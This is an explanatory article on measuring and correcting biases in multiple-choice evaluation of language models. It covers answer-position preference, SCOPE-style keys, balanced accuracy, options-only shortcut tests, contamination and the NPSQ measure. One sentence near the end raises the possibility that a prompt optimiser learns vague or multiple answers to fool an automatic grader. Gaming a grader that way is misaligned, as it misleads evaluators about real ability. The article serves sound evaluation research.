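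Fixed examples can push a model towards some letters. Li and colleagues used the same five examples throughout their MMLU tests. Adding them to the direct-answer prompt widened DeepSeek-V3.2's placement range from 1.6 to 10.1 points and Qwen3-30B's from 8.6 to 19.8. According to *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025), models tend to favour the label that occurs most often in the examples and the labels that appear near the end. Using four examples instead of five allows each of four letters to be the correct answer exactly once. Varying the order of the examples between questions keeps the last one from always having the same answer letter.

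### Putting correct answers in disliked positions

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, propose a key that works against each model's own preference. They first ask the model to choose among meaningless options many times and record how often it picks each position. They then place the correct answers most often in the positions it picks least. If the model picks position i with probability p_i, the share of correct answers there is

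q_i = (1/p_i) / (1/p_1 + 1/p_2 + … + 1/p_n)

The paper's description of the method omits p_i from the numerator, which would give every position the same value, but its theoretical section and appendix have the formula above.

For preferences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula puts 12% of the correct answers at A, 16% at B, 24% at C and 48% at D. A guesser who ignores the content and follows these preferences is right with probability 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.192. In general, for n options with preferences p_i, this probability is n divided by the sum of the 1/p_i. Jeong and colleagues state in the heading of their theorem that it equals 1/n, but they prove that it is at most 1/n, and equal only when the model has no preference.

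If the correct answers are spread evenly across the n positions, a model that guesses by position is right 1/n of the time on average. For example, if it guesses the four letters with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its expected accuracy is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4, or 25%. Any other set of preferences gives the same result, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Random shuffling puts as many correct answers in each position as in any other, so lucky and unlucky guesses average out. Jeong and colleagues object that shuffling still puts some answers where the model guesses most often, but this average already includes those cases.

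The table compares this guesser with the model from the 100-question example.

| Key (A/B/C/D) | Guesser with preferences 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Model from the example |
|---|---|---|
| 40/30/20/10 | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Even | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| 10/20/30/40 | 20.0% | 61.7% |
| SCOPE's key for these preferences | 19.2% | 61.4% |
| All at D | 10.0% | 56.0% |

SCOPE's key therefore overcorrects. A biased guesser scores below chance, and a stronger preference lowers the score further. With preferences of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the guesser would score only 1.3%. Two models with equal knowledge could get different scores because each is tested on a key built to counter its own position preferences. The key also distributes correct answers unevenly across positions, which matters if anyone tunes a prompt on it. In the earlier example, a prompt that made the model always answer D would score 48% without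 using the questions.

Moving correct answers to positions a model rarely chooses is still a useful stress test. When Jeong and colleagues put every correct MMLU answer in the position a model chose least, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 0.670 to 0.533. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 2.0 points, Gemini 1.5 Flash 3.3 and Llama-3-8B 6.1. They take these drops as a sign that the ordinary scores were inflated. But Li and colleagues describe the correct answers in the original MMLU as evenly spread across positions. If so, 0.670 should be close to Haiku's average accuracy across option orders, and 0.533 is its accuracy under an unfavourable order.

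Jeong and colleagues also report that removing the letters left Haiku's MMLU accuracy at 0.671 and shuffling the options left it at 0.646, but doing both lowered it to 0.238. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.849 to 0.255. They interpret these near-chance scores as the models' "pure skill". But each change alone lowered Haiku's accuracy by three points or less, so it's hard to see why the two together would reduce it to near chance. A scoring error seems more likely, since comparing shuffled answers with the unshuffled key would also give about 25%.

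### When uneven frequencies are real information

Taking into account that some answers are more common than others can also be sound reasoning. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that sorts customer messages. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage four in ten are. The same ambiguous message is therefore more likely to be a complaint after the outage, and a system that ignored this would make more mistakes.

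If complaints and other messages are each worded much as before, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the probability should change. Suppose the system correctly gives a message a 40% chance of being a complaint in normal times, which is odds of 2 to 3. Complaints have become four times as common (0.4/0.1) and other messages two-thirds as common (0.6/0.9), so the odds should be 4/(2/3), or 6, times as high. The new odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, so the best answer is now "complaint".

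Systems that rely on old frequencies can become miscalibrated, meaning their stated confidence no longer matches how often they are right. Iqbal and colleagues simulated changes in frequency on five datasets and compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, with a classifier they had trained for each task. In their main test, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the classifier's only on financial sentiment, by 1.7 points. Estimating the new frequencies from unlabelled messages and correcting for them reduced Jev's error by 2.7 points on that dataset and 1.8 on hate speech, the two where it had been worst calibrated, but recalibrating on labelled data helped much more.

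The correction works only if the assumed frequencies are right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a passage given to a language model is correct. On a dataset where one passage in four was correct, the system's calibration error was lowest when it assumed that share, and rose steadily as the assumed share moved further from the true one. On a second dataset, the error was high even at the true share, because other things besides the frequencies had also changed.

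Shuffling the options separately for each question removes any pattern in which letter is correct, but doesn't change how often an answer such as "complaint" is correct. An evaluator can therefore use shuffling to find out whether a prompt depends on a pattern in the letters or in the answers themselves. When the options stay in a fixed order, as they did for the EuroSAT satellite images, each answer always has the same letter, so the two patterns coincide.

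Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, call a predictor shortcut-invariant if its expected error stays the same however the shortcut and the correct label are related. For option letters, this means the predictor is equally accurate whether the correct answer is at A, B, C or D. Such a predictor loses any accuracy it could have gained from the correlation while it lasted. This loss matters little for letters, because a test writer can rearrange them at any time, but it may matter a lot for a class frequency that has been stable for years.

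Methods that remove a model's preference for certain labels can therefore remove a justified preference too. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes contextual calibration, in which the evaluator replaces the test sentence with "N/A", records the probability of each label, and divides the model's later probabilities by these. This resembles PriDe and is reasonable for option letters. But if 40% of the worked examples are complaints because 40% of real messages are, the model may be right to favour "complaint" before it sees the message, and the division would cancel that preference. The designer can restore it by multiplying the calibrated probabilities by the known label frequencies.

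In other cases, favouring the majority class is a fault. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) studied TabPFN, a model that classifies table rows using labelled rows in its input. TabPFN was well calibrated when the two classes were equally common in those labelled rows, but it favoured the majority class more as the imbalance grew.

### Balanced accuracy

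An evaluator who has only one run on an uneven key can still reduce the key's influence by calculating balanced accuracy. This is the unweighted average of four accuracies: those on questions with the answer at A, at B, at C and at D. On the 40/30/20/10 key, the model from the example would have an ordinary accuracy of 68.3% and a balanced accuracy of 65%. A model that always answers A would get 40% and 25%, respectively. The standard deviation that Zheng and colleagues used to measure bias is calculated from the same four accuracies.

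Balanced accuracy is less precise because the rarest letter counts as much as the most common. In this example, only 20 of the 200 questions have their answer at D, and the standard error is 3.9 points, compared with 3.3 if the answers were spread evenly across the letters. Balanced accuracy also can't correct for differences in difficulty between questions with different answer letters, such as when option D is "all of the above". Moving the answers avoids this problem because every question appears with its answer at every letter.

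Whether to use balanced accuracy for classes depends on the purpose. A bank that wants as many messages as possible to reach the right department should use ordinary accuracy, measured with each type of message at a realistic frequency. If missing a rare fraud report is much worse than misrouting a common query, balanced accuracy may be closer to what the bank cares about.

### Balanced keys in human exams

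Human exams had this problem long before language models. Attali and Bar-Hillel found that people who write multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer in the middle positions, and that people who guess tend to choose those positions too. Test-takers can therefore gain marks by guessing because they share the question writers' habit.

Language models also favor certain answer positions when they write questions. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time, so the researchers rotated the answers to spread the correct ones evenly across positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that correct answers were unevenly distributed in questions written by ten models, most of which tended to put the correct answer at A in mathematics.

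Exam boards can avoid the problem by using each letter equally often (balancing the key) or by choosing each correct answer's position at random. Bar-Hillel and Attali argued for randomising, because a balanced key lets a test-taker who keeps count infer some answers. If a 40-question exam has ten answers at each letter, someone who is sure of 36 answers, including ten each at A, B and C, knows that the last four are all D.

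A language model that sees one question per prompt can't keep count this way, so an exactly balanced key is safe and avoids some of the noise that random positions would add. If several questions share a prompt, or earlier questions and their answers stay in the model's context, the evaluator should draw each position at random.

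## Shortcuts that survive every reordering

A model can pass every test of option order without using the question if the text of the correct option gives it away. The clue moves with the option, so neither rotating the list nor balancing the answer key removes it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested for such clues in 11,990 exam questions for candidate judges in Ukraine by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options of each question, in eight random orders. The model picked the correct option all eight times on 1,419 questions (11.8%), while guessing would do so on fewer than one. Such questions could add to a model's stable-correct share even if it ignored the question text.

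### The options-only test

In the options-only test, a model gets the lettered options without the question and has to pick the correct letter. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four open-weight models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible ending for a short scene. People wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

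When correct answers are spread unevenly across the four letters, a model that favors one letter can score above the 25% expected from random guessing. Ovcharov corrects for this by multiplying the share of a model's answers at each letter by the share of correct answers there, then adding the four products. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct on 29.0% of them, so it would be expected to score 28.7% from its letter preferences alone. Its actual score of 29.2% was above 25% but showed almost no use of the options' content.

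A model that scores near chance when shown only the options may be missing clues that another model could find. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick correct answers from the options alone, then tested it on questions outside the training set. On MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%, its options-only accuracy rose from 23% before training to 41% after. A high options-only score doesn't prove that a model relies on these clues when it can also see the question.

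### The correct option in each of four positions

In August 2026, Ovcharov combined the options-only test with the placement test from earlier sections. Three models received only the options of 400 questions, four times each, with the correct option in each position once. Guessing by position alone would again average 25% accuracy.

| Model | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Gap between best and worst position |
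|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 27.1% | 23.9% to 30.4% | 18.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.7% | 32.5% to 38.9% | 52.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 50.2% | 46.1% to 54.2% | 8.5 points |

Sonnet chose the last position 45.0% of the time and the first only 7.7%, so its accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the correct option at A to 65.0% with it at D. Its average was still almost 11 points above chance. GPT-5.6 had little position preference and picked the correct option half the time. Ovcharov calls position bias and recognisable answers "orthogonal". Three models are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the results show that either can be large while the other is small. Balancing the positions corrects for Sonnet's position bias and leaves GPT-5.6's score almost unchanged.

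Ovcharov also replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. Sonnet chose the first option about 9% of the time with all three label sets, which suggests that it avoided that option because of its position. But it chose the last option between 31% and 48% of the time, depending on the labels.

The 400 questions came from a set that Ovcharov had already filtered by removing every question that Haiku, when shown only the options, answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders. Haiku scored only 20.4% on the 8,128 questions that remained, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, so filtering with one model had not stopped stronger models from answering without the question. On a sample of 197 questions, Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. Sonnet's options-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, which is too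 low because a model could now gain by avoiding the option it found most plausible.

The same test found no clues in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% without the question. LEXam's options are references such as "i and iii", which point to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

### Knowledge, guesswork and odd ones out

One of the Ukrainian questions asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong options replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the wording of the law. Someone who knew the Civil Code well could reject that option without reading the question. Success on this item would therefore reflect some legal knowledge, though not the ability to apply it to the question asked. (In NonsenseQA, by contrast, the options are random words,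 so there is nothing to recognise.)

Matching an option to the wording of a statute is not enough to answer most of the questions. Ovcharov searched 280,059 texts of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. Choosing an option whenever it was the only one found would have answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, mainly because the search usually found several options or none.

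*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined what 12 models write when they reason about the options without the question. In this setting, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, or tried to guess the missing question. The guessed question matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time when the model chose the correct option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

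Other reasoning was much shallower. One question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, explaining that it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. Written reasoning may not reveal what determined an answer, but changing the options tests the explanation directly.

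### Is contamination the main cause?

A model may also recognise a set of options because it saw the test in training. Cao, Pan and colleagues argue in *Does Question Really Matter?* (AAAI 2026) that this contamination is the main reason models can answer correctly from the options alone. They tested 17 open-weight models on six benchmarks.

Shuffling the options, with the question still withheld, barely changed average accuracy on ARC, which went from 38.37% to 38.19%. Position preference therefore can't explain why accuracy was 13 points above chance.

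Cao and colleagues next kept each correct option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They suspect that the models had memorised particular combinations of options. But the replacement also removes the relations between options that help a model guess the missing question or spot an odd one out, which could also explain the drop.

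Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a model on test questions from 15 subjects and kept another 15 as a control. The table shows options-only accuracy before and after training. CMMLU is a Chinese test similar to MMLU.

| Model and benchmark | Trained subjects | Control subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CMMLU | 33.3% to 62.9% | 32.0% to 34.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 30.8% to 63.1% | 27.7% to 36.5% |

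This shows that contamination can produce very high options-only scores, but not how much it contributed to the scores of released models, whose training data the researchers could not inspect. The 8.8-point rise on MMLU's control subjects suggests that Llama-2-7B learned something that carried over to questions it had not seen. Chandak and colleagues' result on MMLU-Pro supports the same conclusion.

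Two direct tests found little evidence that memorisation helps models answer. Balepur and colleagues (2024) showed models each question with four identical or blank options, so that only a memorised letter could help, and accuracy was barely above the baseline. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word on 8.6% of the questions, so it had probably seen some of them. But it was no better at answering those questions from the options alone than the others, although the margin of error was wide. Contamination is probably one cause among several, and its importance likely varies by model and benchmark.

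The options-only test is therefore unreliable for detecting whether a single question is contaminated. Cao and colleagues' detector flags a question if the model picks the correct option in at least two of four shuffles. A model guessing independently on each shuffle would do that on 26% of four-option questions. In their trial, the detector found 84.7% of the contaminated questions, and 76.4% of the questions it flagged were contaminated, so it also flagged about 26% of the clean ones. The contaminated questions all came from HellaSwag and the clean ones from MMLU, so differences between the benchmarks may have made contaminated and clean questions easier to tell apart.

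### How far the question shifts an answer

Instead of comparing accuracy with and without the question, an evaluator can compare the probabilities a model gives to each option. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, call their measure the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ:

NPSQ(x) = (log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)) / (−log P(x | C))

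The model gives option x probability P(x | Q, C) when it sees the question Q and the choices C, and P(x | C) when it sees only the choices. NPSQ is 0 if the question makes no difference, negative if it makes the option less likely, and 1 if it makes the option certain. The option with the highest NPSQ counts as the model's answer.

Suppose the question raises the probability of option X from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of option Y from 0.1 to 0.3. Ordinary scoring would pick X, but NPSQ would pick Y because its NPSQ is 0.48, compared with 0.26 for X.

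Cho and colleagues also count how often the options matter more than the question. They take the two highest-scoring options and compare the leader's advantage without the question to the advantage the question adds. In the example, the question narrowed X's lead, so the lead comes entirely from the options. With lettered lists, the options mattered more on roughly 20% to 40% of questions. When the model saw no list and the evaluator compared how probable each option's text was as a continuation, the figure was about 50% to 60%.

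Cho and colleagues' most striking test replaces one wrong option with an irrelevant phrase. In an example from their conference slides, a man takes a loaf of bread out of the oven, and a wrong ending becomes "Hello, everyone." The phrase is common, so a language model assigns it a high probability after almost any text. When Llama-3.1-8B scored HellaSwag endings as continuations, it chose the greeting on 93% of questions under ordinary scoring and on fewer than 0.2% under NPSQ. NPSQ was less effective with lettered lists. An option telling the model to ignore the others drew 27.5% of MMLU answers under ordinary scoring and 10.1% under NPSQ.

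NPSQ can also discard useful knowledge. On lettered MMLU questions, the options mattered more than the question in 23.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but 60% of those answers were correct, compared with 70% of the rest. If a model recognises the true option immediately and the question only confirms it, NPSQ gives the model little credit. NPSQ is therefore better as a measure of the question's influence than as a replacement for accuracy.

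It can also mix up the two problems that Ovcharov separated, because in a lettered list P(x | C) depends on the option's position as well as its content. An evaluator can reduce the effect of position by averaging the log probabilities over the same rotations, with and without the question, before applying the formula.

### Sorting with the question hidden or swapped

Evaluators can add the same tests to a sorting experiment by running two more versions of each prompt, one that shows the model the options without the question and one that shows them with a different question. A similarity ranker also reads the question, so in both versions it must still sort by the original one. The model doesn't see that question, so any gain over random order comes from the ranker's ordering.

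The results of this test would be especially easy to interpret on Raimondi and Gabbrielli's intent data, because the labels are the same for every message and so give no clue to any particular message's intent. If the message were hidden and the model always chose the first label, its accuracy would equal the ranker's own.

The options in ordinary questions may themselves contain clues to the answer, so each version needs its own random-order baseline. The table extends the invented example of the company with the useful ranker and shows correct answers out of 1,000.

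| What the model sees | Random order | Sorted by the original question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 620 | 660 | 40 |
| No question | 330 | 395 | 65 |
| Different question | 265 | 335 | 70 |

In random order, the model gets 33% right from the options alone, 8 points above chance. Sorting adds 6.5 points, even though the model still can't see the question. This gain is larger than with the original question because the model has less content to use, so its answers depend more on position. Subtracting the hidden-question gain (65) from the original-question gain (40) would therefore be meaningless. The hidden-question gain shows that the order gives the model information from the ranker, while the shuffled-ranker control measures how much that information adds when the model can read the question.

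If sorting helps only when the model sees the original question, the order may be making the options easier to compare rather than revealing the answer. The evaluator can also hide the question and sort the options by their scores for a different question. Any gain over random order would then come from the options themselves. This could happen if the ranker favoured short options and the correct ones tended to be short.

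Hiding the question makes the prompt unusual, and some models refuse to answer it, which is why Cao and colleagues left out chat models. The evaluator should report how many responses contain no answer. Swapping in another question keeps the prompt looking normal but can mislead the model towards a wrong option, especially with intent labels, because the swapped-in message has its own correct label in the same list.

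In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) tested a similarity scorer, which is similar to a ranker. The scorer compares a vector for the question with one for each option, so option order cannot affect it. Pairing the options with a different question lowered its accuracy to 24.2% on average, about chance, which shows that its success depended on the question.

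Before any training, similarity alone scored only 26% to 34% on Mantha's medical questions, depending on the language model and the prompt, so a ranker of this kind may help little on exam questions. One untrained version scored 24.2% on the roughly one-fifth of questions containing words such as "not" or "except", compared with 29.8% on the rest. The option most similar to the question may well be wrong when such words appear, so an evaluator should report the sorting gain on these questions separately.

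With four rotations for random order and one sorted prompt, each extra version takes five calls per four-option question.

### Asking for an answer without options

Another check is to show the model the question without the options and let it write its own answer. This removes clues in the options, and there is no order to exploit. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the two formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They measure how much accuracy a model gains from the options beyond lucky guesses:

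E = M − (F + (1 − F)/k)

M is multiple-choice accuracy, F is free-text accuracy and k is the number of options. (The formula is rearranged from the original.) The part in brackets is the expected score if the model guesses at random whenever it can't answer in free text. With four options, a free-text score of 60% predicts 70%, so a multiple-choice score of 80% gives an E of 10 points. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher on multiple choice than in free text. When models reasoned only before the options appeared, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance.

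Grading errors can inflate this gap. If the model in the example had answered 65% correctly and the grader had marked 5 points' worth of those answers wrong, E should have been about 6 points instead of 10. GPT-4.1 mini scored 46.7% on MMLU with text-similarity matching, and 83.4% when Hanna and Feng let it see the options while it wrote. Much of the original loss therefore probably came from how the model worded its answers, although seeing the options could also have helped it find the right one.

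Language models grade better when they have the correct answer to compare with. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with a reliable automatic checker on difficult mathematics problems, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters, asked only whether a free-form answer matched the correct one, reached 0.97. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

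Those results cover only questions that make sense without options and have one correct answer. This filter removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the grader with vague or multiple answers, which a prompt optimiser might learn to produce.

The gap between the formats also depends on the model and the language. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice accuracy with the highest free-text score from three graders. Multiple-choice accuracy was higher by an average of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 points for GPT-4o mini. The gap was 32 points for GPT-5 on Arabic questions.

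Free-text answers can't replace the sorting test, because they involve no list to sort, but they can help explain its result. An evaluator can compare each free-text answer with the option the same model picks from the sorted list. If the free-text answer is right and the pick is wrong, the evaluator can show the options again in random order to see whether sorting caused the error.
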